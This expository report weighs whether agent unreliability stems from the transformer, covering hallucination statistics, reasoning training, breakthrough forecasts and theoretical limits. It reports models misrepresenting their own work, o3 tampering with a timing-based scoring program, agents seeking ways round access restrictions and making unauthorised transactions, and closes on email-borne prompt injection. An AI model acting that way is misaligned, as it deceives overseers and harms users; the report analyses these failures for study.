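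Reasoning later made these skills more useful. OpenAI (2025) reports that o3 and the smaller o4-mini can crop or transform an image while they work through a problem. *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, a review of 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools, about three points more than without them, on a difficult test that combined images with expert knowledge from 100 fields.

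But once models could interpret images, they could also make mistakes about them. OpenAI gave its models questions about scientific charts with all the charts removed. o3 responded deceptively in 87% of cases and GPT-5 in 9%, for example by answering as though they had the chart. Both models can process images, so multimodality doesn't explain the difference. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them.

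Agents that operate a screen have improved a lot since then. OpenAI calls its own GPT-6 Astra the world's best model for using a computer, but independent results for the field as a whole are less impressive. On OSWorld 2.0, for example, the best agent completed only about a fifth of the tasks.

OpenAI also tested how often its agents cause harm while using workplace programs for email, web browsing, project management and sales. The tasks had ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be done safely. In half of the tests, the agent also received a written policy on when to stop and ask the user for approval. The table gives OpenAI's figures for the share of cases with an unintended outcome.

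| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any unintended outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

These rates are higher than normal use would produce, because OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes. Even so, 4.3% would be alarming for an agent that pays out refunds. The comparison also provides little evidence that multimodality makes agents more reliable, because both models work from images and the gains came from training in careful behaviour and, especially for the older model, from written instructions.

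None of these figures separates the effect of training on text and images together from the effect of attaching an image encoder to a finished language model. Multimodality clearly widened the range of jobs an agent can attempt, but it is much harder to say whether it made agents more dependable at any particular job.

### Reasoning models

Language models could reason to some extent before developers trained them for it. Adding "let's think step by step" to a prompt was enough to improve their answers. Developers then used reinforcement learning to make models reason step by step by default. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model, o1, in late 2024, and in January 2025 DeepSeek's R1 showed other developers how to build one.

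During this training, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks its answers. In the simple version that Thinking Machines used, a correct answer earns a reward, and the training software subtracts the average reward for that problem from each attempt's reward. For example, if a correct answer earns 1 and 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The software then adjusts the model's weights to make the text of correct attempts more likely and that of wrong ones less likely.

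This should make a model more consistent on the problems it practises. If all 16 attempts at a problem have the same result, they all score exactly 0 and the model learns nothing, so all the learning comes from problems it solves only some of the time. This also makes the last few errors slow to remove. A model with a 50% chance of success will almost always have mixed results in 16 attempts, but with a 99% chance it will have them about 15% of the time, and with a 99.9% chance only 1.6% of the time. This fits the Princeton group's guess that each tenfold cut in unreliability will take about as much work as the one before.

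The effect on capability was large and fast. According to *Thinking Models Solve Bigger Problems*, an early version of o1 beat GPT-4o, which doesn't use this kind of reasoning, by 43 percentage points on a mathematics competition and by 22 points on a test of PhD-level science questions. In competitive programming, it placed in the 62nd percentile of human contestants, compared with the 11th for GPT-4o. These gains required much more computation. On the same set of tests, Gemini 3 Flash scored 71 with reasoning and 55 without it, but used about 22 times as many tokens.

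There are also good reasons to expect reliability to improve. In Thinking Machines' experiments, models trained in this way began to check their work and backtrack when an approach failed. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, reasoning also removed the harmful effect of earlier errors. Yet in the Princeton study, reasoning models had a smaller lead in reliability than in accuracy.

#### The o3 setback

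By one measure, reliability got worse with OpenAI's second generation of reasoning models. OpenAI reported that o3 hallucinated on 33% of the questions in PersonQA, an internal test that asks for publicly available facts about people, compared with 16% for the older o1. The smaller o4-mini hallucinated on 48%.

Accuracy rose at the same time, from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. If the accuracy and hallucination rates are both shares of all the questions, which their totals are consistent with, o1 neither answered correctly nor hallucinated on 37% of the questions, and o3 on only 8%. So o3 attempted 29 percentage points more of the test, gaining 12 points of right answers and 17 points of wrong ones. This agrees with OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims overall, both true and false. If wrong answers were subtracted from right ones, o1 would have scored 31 points and o3 26.

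Willison (2025) doubted that this result deserved so many headlines, since OpenAI had published hardly any details of PersonQA. The doubt is fair, because the gap between the two models was much smaller on SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, with hallucination rates of 51% for o3 and 44% for o1. But the rate still rose, and OpenAI said it would need more research to understand why.

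The scoring problem that Kalai and colleagues describe is a plausible cause. A program that checks only the final answer rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer, and gives "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake. This does little harm in mathematics, because a model can often work out an answer it didn't know. It does more harm when the answer can't be found by reasoning, as with a stranger's birthday.

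#### What changed afterwards

Results from OpenAI's next generation of models suggest that hallucination depends a good deal on what the training rewards. On SimpleQA without web access, o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, so it almost never declined to answer. Its successor, the small reasoning version of GPT-5, got 22% right but only 26% wrong, according to OpenAI. The newer model gave nearly as many right answers and about a third as many wrong ones. Both are reasoning models of the same general kind, so this gain in reliability didn't require a new breakthrough or more capability.

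The full-sized model improved far less. GPT-5's reasoning version got 55% of the questions right and 40% wrong, compared with 54% and 46% for o3 in the same report. When GPT-5 didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 89% of the time, which agrees with the very high hallucination rate that Artificial Analysis found for it a few months later. OpenAI's claim of far fewer errors should therefore be read with some care, because GPT-5 made fewer mistakes in ordinary conversation but still mostly guessed when it didn't know the answer to a hard question of fact.

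Current models have improved further. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors, and found it made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. But no OpenAI model is among the three best for accuracy, hallucination rate or net score on the current version of Artificial Analysis' test.

An agent's false reports about its own work may matter more than its false claims about the world. OpenAI gave its models coding jobs with an obstacle they couldn't remove, such as missing network access. o3 misrepresented what it had done in 47% of cases, compared with 17% for GPT-5. On a later, similar test, GPT-5.6 Sol did this four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. These gains can reverse, as they did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

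#### Failures that reasoning training encourages

A model trained to pass checks may learn to tamper with them. METR asked an early version of o3 to speed up a piece of code. In 5 of 24 runs, the model tampered with the scoring program, for instance by changing how it measured time so that the code appeared to run almost instantly. OpenAI reports that o3 tried something like this in about 1% of attempts across all of METR's tasks. That average is low, but a manager would need to know which jobs the agent is likely to cheat on.

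Persistence has a similar drawback. OpenAI tested agents on office tasks, starting each run where the agent met a restriction, such as an error message denying it access. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the restriction in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 19%. OpenAI built this test after it finished training Astra, so the improvement isn't just the result of practising on the same cases. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and the tests left out the extra safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. Still, 19% is a high rate for an agent that has to respect a refund limit.

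Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning can leave out information that affected its answer, so people can't always rely on it to see why the model acted as it did. When researchers slipped a hint into the prompt, a model might use it and never mention it. A refund agent's notes could therefore give a sensible reason for a payment the agent made for a different reason. Reading the notes may still catch some mistakes, but it can't replace checking the payment.

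### The five compared

The five changes overlapped with one another and with steady growth in data, computing power and later training, so it is hard to credit any effect to one of them alone. The table's evidence ratings are rough judgements of how well the studies separate each change from the rest.

| Breakthrough | Kind of change | Limit removed | Effect on capability | Effect on reliability | Strength of evidence |
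|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large language models | New network, trained on much more text | Need for a separate training set for each task | Very large | Mixed: one model can do many jobs, but it also states invented facts fluently | Strong for capability, moderate for the causes of hallucination |
| LoRA | Training method | Cost of storing and training customised models | Small: matches full fine-tuning in most cases | Unknown; any benefit comes from fine-tuning itself | Strong for cost, almost none for reliability |
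| Retrieval-augmented generation | System design | Missing, private or out-of-date knowledge | Large for questions that depend on documents | Fewer hallucinations, but new failures from bad searches, broken tools and planted text | Moderate: one independent study from 2024, then mostly developers' own tests |
| Natively multimodal models | Training data and inputs, sometimes with changes to the network | Dependence on text | Large for images and for work on a screen | Unclear; later gains came mainly from other training | Weak: no comparison isolates joint training |
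| Reasoning models | Training method | Poor performance on problems with many steps | Very large in mathematics and code | Moderate gains overall, with a rise in false answers from o1 to o3 and large improvements since | Strong for capability, moderate for reliability |

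## Do past breakthroughs make another one likely?

None of the five breakthroughs made agents dependable, but all five came between 2017 and 2024, which might suggest that another is due soon. The transformer, the network behind large language models, dates from 2017. RAG followed in 2020 and LoRA in 2021. Google announced Gemini, which it described as natively multimodal, in December 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024.

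### What counting implies

Five breakthroughs in about seven years is a rate of 0.71 a year. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a constant rate *r*, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is 1 − exp(−*rt*). At this rate, the chance is 76% over two years. If only one of the five sharply raised reliability, the rate of such breakthroughs is one in about seven years, and the chance of another within two years is 25%.

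These numbers are only illustrative because they depend heavily on how one counts. A period that starts and ends with a breakthrough makes breakthroughs look more frequent than they are, so the table also includes counts that run to 2026, assuming that nothing since September 2024 belongs on the list.

| Way of counting | Rate per year | Chance of another within two years |
|---|---|---|
| All five, 2017 to 2024 | 0.71 | 76% |
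| The four after the transformer, 2017 to 2026 | 0.44 | 59% |
| One that sharply raised reliability, 2017 to 2024 | 0.14 | 25% |
| One that sharply raised reliability, 2017 to 2026 | 0.11 | 20% |

One event is also too few to estimate a rate precisely. With one breakthrough in seven years, the 95% confidence interval for the chance of another within two years runs from under 1% to about 80%. The true count may even be zero, since reasoning models are the only real candidate and their effect on reliability was moderate. A count of zero would put the chance at 0%, but the same method would have given every first breakthrough a 0% chance before it happened.

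A bigger problem is that people drew up the list after they knew which ideas had worked. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues published capsule networks, a new design for recognising images, a few months after the transformer appeared. Capsule networks attracted a lot of attention but never came into wide use, and no list of breakthroughs includes them. The items on the list also differ greatly in importance. LoRA reduced the computing resources needed for fine-tuning, while the transformer underlies almost everything that came later.

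The rate of breakthroughs is also unlikely to be constant. Far more people and money now go into AI research than in 2017, which should bring new ideas sooner, but researchers may already have found the easier ones.

### How much progress came from new architectures

Measuring what each advance contributed avoids some of these problems. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) did this for the transformer, using about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. The paper measured how much training computation an advance saves. A new design that predicts text as well as the old one after half the computation has a "compute-equivalent gain" of 2.

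Better algorithms of all kinds halved the computation needed about every eight months, a gain of about 22,000-fold over nine years. The transformer accounted for a 7.2-fold gain (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 45.7). Because gains multiply, Ho and colleagues compare their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer contributed about 20% of the total, or nearly two years of ordinary progress.

Over the same nine years, developers increased the computation they actually used about a millionfold, which improved performance more than all the new algorithms combined. If both sources of growth are counted, the transformer's share falls to about 8%. That figure could be too low, because the transformer may have made it worthwhile to spend so much on computing.

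Ho and colleagues also checked whether progress sped up at some point. It was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but the other dividing years they tried made little difference. They found no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, though they had too little data to rule out a smaller one.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) give the transformer much more credit. They trained small transformers and small LSTMs, the kind of network that transformers replaced, and compared them at several sizes. The transformer needed 7.9 times less computation to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better level. If the trend continues up to the computing budgets of 2023, the transformer would need 352 times less.

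That would be 72% of the progress they could account for, again measured on a logarithmic scale. Another 16% came from a better rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger network and more training text, which is not an architectural change. Most of the other improvements they tested each gave a gain of less than a factor of 2.

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that long periods of refinement alternate with rare changes of architecture, and that future progress may also depend on "fundamentally new architectures". This is the best quantitative support for the narrow version of the argument, that only a new kind of network will be enough. But it requires a very long extrapolation, because their largest model had 29 million weights, about a six-thousandth of GPT-3's 175 billion. A small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the estimated gain a lot. At a similar computing budget,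 Ho and colleagues estimated a gain of 6.6, compared with Gundlach and colleagues' 352. The estimates differ mainly because Ho and colleagues assumed that a transformer cuts prediction error by the same proportion at every size.

If the larger estimate is right, a single leap can look like years of steady progress. Compared with LSTMs, modern transformers gain about 63% in efficiency every year, but only because developers train them with more computation and the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with a basic transformer, the same models have a fixed twofold gain and show no yearly progress. So a smooth trend doesn't rule out that architecture matters most, but it also doesn't show that researchers are still finding improvements as large as the transformer.

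### The speed-up since 2024

Both of those studies stop in 2023, before reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines scores from many tests into one index. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. The growth of METR's time horizons also sped up by 40% in October 2024.

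Epoch AI notes that the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. April is five months before the first reasoning models came out, so either the date is imprecise or something else started the acceleration. Reasoning models seem to account for much of the progress since then. Epoch AI later estimated that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

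Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well eight kinds of curve fit four measures of capability. On three, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. This is good evidence that a new idea can quickly change the trend, though the idea was a way of training the existing architecture. Developers also began using more computation per answer and more reinforcement learning at about the same time, so the effects of these changes are hard to separate.

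The acceleration may not extend to messy work. The three measures that showed it mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. The fourth, WeirdML, did not show it. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for such tight limits. But it has only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration. An agent that handles refunds also has few attempts, because it can't keep sending payments until one is right.

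If the index gains twice as many points per year, that doesn't mean capability is growing twice as fast, either. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ, where the size of a point depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

None of this evidence measures reliability. Ho et al. and Gundlach et al. studied how well models predict text, Epoch AI's index combines test scores, and METR's usual time horizon requires only 50% success. The Princeton study found only small gains in reliability over almost exactly the period of faster growth.

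### The case of self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the closest example of a machine that became dependable in a messy setting. In 1995, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University crossed the United States in a car that steered itself for about 98% of the way. The researchers worked the pedals. In 2009, Google started the project that became Waymo, and in 2015 a blind man rode alone in one of its cars on public roads in Austin, Texas. Waymo opened a service without safety drivers to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, 25 years after the Carnegie Mellon trip and 11 years after Google's project began.

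Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work from 2017 to 2022, calls this slow improvement in reliability the "march of nines". In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine, and that each further nine (99%, then 99.9%) takes about the same amount of work. He recalled a perfect ride in an early Waymo car around 2014, and estimated that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there.

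That is roughly two years per added nine of reliability. Ord's half-life model gives the same pace for AI agents if time horizons grow at their older rate, and a faster pace if they grow at the recent rate. The agreement could easily be a coincidence, since Karpathy's numbers are a rough recollection. But the Princeton group expects the same pattern in agents.

Waymo's published safety record is good. In a 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues, most of whom work for the company, compared the crash rates of Waymo cars over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel with those of human drivers in the same areas. The Waymo cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injuries. Such crashes are rare, so the exact figure is uncertain, and an independent analysis would be more convincing. Still, few AI systems have nearly this much evidence of reliability from real use.

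New kinds of neural networks were essential to making Waymo's driverless cars reliable. Cars became much better at recognising objects after 2012, when deep networks began to outperform older methods of computer vision. Later networks improved the cars' predictions of what other drivers would do. But Waymo also relies on a lot of other engineering. Its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, so that one sensor can make up for another's weakness. The company prepares detailed maps, practises in simulation and employs remote staff who can advise a car that is unsure. It also opened its service one area at a time and didn't offer freeway rides to the public until November 2025. Nobody has worked out how much each of these contributed to the cars' reliability.

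Some of these measures made the setting less messy rather than improving the driver, and unusual events can still cause trouble. When a power cut darkened traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the road. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a confirmation request, and that these requests piled up.

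An agent that only handles refunds is much like a self-driving car in a mapped city. It does one job repeatedly, and the shop can restrict which orders it may touch. A general office assistant gets a different kind of task every day and has no comparable limits, so the comparison with cars gives less reason for hope about it. In other ways, agents face an easier problem than cars. They can practise on copies of real software without hurting anyone, and many office jobs would require less reliability than driving does.

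### What forecasters expect

Karpathy expects agents to need about a decade before they can work like employees. He attributes this both to missing abilities, such as continual learning, and to the slow work of raising reliability from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, so his view falls between the case for a leap and the case for steady improvement.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, puts more weight on missing ideas. In 2025 interviews, he said that artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of people, may need one or two more breakthroughs, though larger versions of present methods might be enough. One of his reasons is that models are inconsistent. They can perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad and still make mistakes in much simpler mathematics. This supports the argument for a leap, but Hassabis is talking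 about a much higher goal than an agent that can dependably handle a shop's refunds.

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), written for British policymakers, describes five possible futures without choosing between them. In "Slow Burn", progress slows after 2028 because of limited computing power, a shortage of good data for specialised work and the limitations of current architectures. By 2030, AI systems outperform experts in software engineering and other work that is easy to check. They are more reliable than in 2026, but people still sometimes have to step in. They also struggle with open-ended tasks and don't retain skills they learn on the job. In this scenario, the slowdown suggests that AI needs fundamentally new architectures, and a later breakthrough could catch institutions off guard.

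This scenario is close to the narrow version of the argument, but it is only one of five. Progress also slows in "Open Frontier", because conflict disrupts the supply of computing. In the other three, AI matches or outperforms most people at most cognitive tasks by about 2030. The scenarios show that officials consider a stall plausible, but the Government Office for Science gives no probabilities and stresses that the scenarios aren't predictions.

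In 2026, the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, published scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from a stall to rapid acceleration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also describes a slowdown, steady progress and acceleration as plausible.

### Whether AI could speed up the search

Past rates would be a poor guide if AI systems took over much of the research. Better AI could find better algorithms, which would produce better AI, and so on. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate when this loop would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing. It would do so if the product of three numbers were greater than 1:

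- the return to research, meaning how much faster algorithms improve in the long run when research effort grows faster;
- how much more effective research becomes as AI becomes more capable;
- how much more capable AI becomes as algorithms improve.

Algorithms and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. The effect of better algorithms on capability is about 6.5, on a scale based on Epoch AI's index. The effect of capability on research must therefore be at least 1/6.5, which means each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% or so more productive. From reports of how much AI helps engineers, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each point currently adds about 9%, and that this figure is rising.

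The threshold is very uncertain. By one estimate, algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold. With the other numbers unchanged, that would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough to meet it. However, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing that goes to AI coding rose 100-fold in six months. If research effort has been growing much faster than assumed, the return to research is lower and the threshold is higher. In a note published by METR (2026), two members of the team say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. According to Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that the pace of progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but also warned that the public had to rely heavily on its judgement.

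Faster research might still not produce a new architecture. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with architectures, which take many. Progress could then speed up briefly and stall. For example, if two parts of training each take half the computation, eliminating one part would only halve the total. They also point out that AI could improve quickly at narrow tasks such as optimising algorithms without improving much at the broader work that most of the economy needs.

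The transformer shows why new architectures are expensive to test. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, most of its advantage appears only in very large models, so a small experiment would have badly underestimated it. A better architecture may already exist and look unremarkable because nobody has tried it at full size. An architecture that made agents more reliable would be even harder to recognise, since researchers would have to train a large model and then run it many times on the same long tasks.

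## Is unreliability caused by the present architecture?

Searching for a new network is worthwhile only if the transformer causes agents' unreliability. Researchers have proposed several causes. One way to judge each is to ask whether it would remain if developers replaced the transformer with another network and trained and ran the new one in the same way.

### Different answers to the same prompt

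The software that runs a language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by the model's probabilities. Developers can make it always pick the most likely token by setting a parameter called temperature to 0. Even then, the same prompt often produces different answers.

Horace He explained why in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them can change the result. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in a batch, and the batch's size affects how it splits up long sums. The numbers behind one user's answer therefore depend slightly on how busy the server is. This usually makes no difference, but when two tokens are almost equally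 likely, it can change which one the model picks, and every token after that may change too.

Horace He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two responses picked at random had less than an 8% chance of matching in full. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

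To fix this, He rewrote three of the model's basic operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the fix raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42, though He had not tried hard to make it fast. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers have since built on this work in SGLang, a program for serving language models.

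So this cause lies in the serving software, and the fix did not change the network. A different network would probably have the same problem, because it would also add up long lists of numbers in batches.

An agent that always gives the same answer can still be wrong. If an agent with a 75% chance of success on every task is run at temperature 0 on a server with He's fix, it will either always succeed or always fail at each task. Its outcome consistency in repeated tests rises from 0.25 to 1, but it will probably still fail at about a quarter of the tasks. If it picks the wrong one of a customer's two orders, retrying with the same prompt will repeat the mistake. Real customers hardly ever send exactly the same prompt twice. Even a new date or a spelling mistake changes it, so the shop would see roughly as many errors as before. The main benefit is that engineers can reproduce a failure and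 study it.

### Confident errors

Confident false statements are harder to trace to one cause. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining, the first stage of training, produces such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true. They compare writing true statements with the easier task of telling true statements from false ones.

Suppose someone mixes equal numbers of true statements from the training text and false ones chosen at random. A language model can sort them if we count a statement as true whenever the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

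error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − two correction terms

The first correction is the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is tiny for facts such as birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong alternatives. The second measures how far off the model's probabilities are at the threshold, and ordinary pretraining tends to keep it small. With both corrections small, a model that misclassifies 10% of statements will make errors in at least about 20% of what it writes.

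Sorting is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. For these, the proof uses Alan Turing's rule that the share of observations that occurred exactly once is a good estimate of how much remains unseen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model with only pretraining will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

The proof covers any system that closely fits the distribution of its training text, whether or not it uses a transformer or next-token prediction. An older version, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, is weaker than the paper's title suggests. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this version defines a fact as anything found in the kind of document the model learned from, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it was true.

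A poor architecture can add errors of its own. Language models in the 1980s often predicted each word from only the two before it. If the text is "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model uses only "out of" and has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If prompts about men and women are equally common, it will be wrong at least half the time, and only a different kind of model can do better.

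Some weaknesses that seem to come from the architecture have been fixed without changing it. In ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" each time. One likely reason is that language models receive words in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of letters. R1, the reasoning model based on V3, gets the right answer, 1, by spelling the word out first.

Errors from pretraining also don't have to survive later training. Kalai and colleagues note that a simple program with a list of answers and a calculator would never hallucinate if it replied "I don't know" to everything else. To stop tests from rewarding guesses, they propose to give each question a confidence threshold *t*, award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for "I don't know", and subtract *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, its average score for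 answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above 0 only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs 9 points, so a model that is 80% sure loses a point on average by answering. A threshold of 0 is the usual scoring, under which mistakes cost nothing and any guess with some chance of being right beats "I don't know". Of ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

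*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) argues the opposite, that hallucination is intrinsic to the transformer. On this view, a transformer learns how words relate to other words but has no access to the world they describe, so it produces fluent text whether or not anything supports it. This is a conceptual argument, not a proof, and most of it would apply to any other network trained only on text. It also doesn't explain how OpenAI cut wrong answers by about two thirds between two small reasoning models while right answers hardly changed. Training seems to be the main cause of confident errors.

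### Limits on what a transformer can compute

Some researchers argue that transformers cannot perform certain computations. A transformer passes the text through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) compares it to a circuit of limited depth, which can do many operations in parallel but only a few in sequence. A problem that needs a long chain of steps, each depending on the last, is therefore difficult for a transformer that has to answer immediately.

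*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) studies function composition, a short chain of steps. For example, a prompt lists everyone's mother and everyone's profession, then asks for the profession of John's mother. The model must find John's mother and then look up her profession.

Their proof imagines three people. Grace has the list of mothers, Faye has the list of professions, and Xavier has to answer the question. Grace and Faye can each send Xavier a message but can't talk to each other. Faye doesn't know whose profession Xavier will need, so her message has to contain the whole list, which takes *n* log₂ *n* bits for *n* people and *n* possible professions. One layer of a transformer has the same difficulty. If it has *H* attention heads (units that each gather information from the text), and each head produces *d* numbers of *p* bits,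 the layer can carry only *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits from the list of professions to the place where the answer must appear. If the list takes more bits than that, the layer will get some answers wrong.

For example, a layer with 96 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number can carry about 198,000 bits, enough for a list of roughly 14,000 people. With twice as many people, the layer would get at least 18% of questions wrong on average over random lists. That is a very long list for a single layer, and large models have dozens of layers. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their proof does not work for more than one layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends the approach to several layers with longer chains of lookups.

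Peng and colleagues also argue that transformers with any fixed number of layers can't solve some problems if they answer at once, but this rests on an unproven conjecture. Such a transformer can do its work with very little memory, growing only with the logarithm of the prompt's length. Computer scientists widely believe that this isn't enough for some problems, such as determining whether a series of allowed moves leads from one position to another. Even if they are right, the limit applies only to problems above some unknown size.

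#### What intermediate steps and tools change

These limits matter much less if the model can write down intermediate steps. Once it has written "John's mother is Helen", only one lookup remains. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer that writes *T* intermediate steps can compute anything a circuit with *T* gates can, as long as *T* grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. In one of its tests, transformers had to combine a series of rearrangements of five objects. Without intermediate steps, they mostly got about 20% right, no better than guessing.

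*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a few intermediate steps add little power to a transformer, and that many problems may need a number of steps proportional to the length of the input. It also notes that such proofs show what a transformer could do with the right weights, not whether training will find them. This matters for reliability because an agent may be able to do a task in principle and still often get it wrong.

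Transformers with unlimited steps and memory can in theory carry out any computation that a computer can, according to work reviewed in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026). Real models can read and write only a limited amount of text, so this result is as idealised as the impossibility proofs.

Tools can supply the missing memory. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) studies recurrent networks, which read text in order and keep a running memory of fixed size. A network with *B* bits of memory can be in at most 2ᴮ states, and a tool with limited memory adds almost nothing. But one very simple tool with unlimited memory lets the network do any computation. For many practical purposes, an agent that can save files and run programs already has such a tool.

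A different network wouldn't necessarily do better without these aids. *Limits of Deep Learning* (2024) proves that a single layer of a state-space model, one of the main alternatives to the transformer, has similar trouble with function composition.

#### The broader claims

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, go much further. They start from the fact that a transformer does roughly *N*²*d* operations on a prompt of *N* tokens, where *d* is the number of values that represent each token. The number doesn't depend on how hard the question is. A small Llama model, for example, always did 109,243,372,873 operations on a prompt of 17 tokens. They conclude that a model can't do any task that requires more operations than it does on the prompt. They argue that the same limit applies to an agent that uses the model, and to a second agent that checks the first one's work.

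This argument compares the work needed for a whole task with the work a model does to produce one token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens runs its network 10,000 times, and an agent can write a short program and let an ordinary computer do the calculation. Sikka and Sikka reply that reasoning models can't write nearly enough tokens for the hardest tasks. That is true of checking all of the roughly 10¹⁷ routes through 20 cities, but any other network would have to check just as many. Sikka and Sikka also call their view of reasoning models intuitive and leave a rigorous analysis for later work.

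When a task is too hard to compute, a model can answer "I don't know" and doesn't have to invent an answer. Most of a refund agent's work also needs very little computation. For example, checking that a payment matches an order takes one lookup and one comparison.

Other proofs use computability theory to show that any language model must hallucinate on some input, but they don't show how often this will happen. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) accepts these proofs but argues that the rate can still be negligible.

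*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) offers more direct evidence, though from old models. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time. After training on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, GPT-3 was nearly perfect on the problem sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. It also seemed to rely on matching patterns, since 82.3% of the correct answers for products of a four-digit and a two-digit number came with at least one mistake in the working.

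Dziri and colleagues also prove a version of the compounding-error argument. If an agent goes wrong at each step with probability *ε* and recovers from an earlier mistake with probability at most *c*, its success rate on very long tasks is at most about *c*/(*c* + *ε*). They assume that a model recovers only by luck, so *c* is close to 0 and so is the success rate. But if a model makes errors on 1% of steps and recovers with a probability of 9%, the ceiling stays at about 90% however long the task gets. They add that transformers can in principle express all the tasks they tested, and that the proof applies to autoregressive models in general. GPT-5 later kept a running total for more than 2,000 steps at an 80% success rate, so the poor results of 2023 were not caused by a fixed limit of the transformer.

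### Instructions and data in one stream

When the refund agent reads an email, the model receives the email, the shop's rules and the results of earlier tool calls as one sequence of tokens. The harness can add labels to show where the email starts and ends, but the labels are also tokens. Training makes the model likely to follow the shop's rules and treat the email as information, but nothing in the network guarantees that it will. The model can therefore follow a sentence in the email as if it were an instruction.

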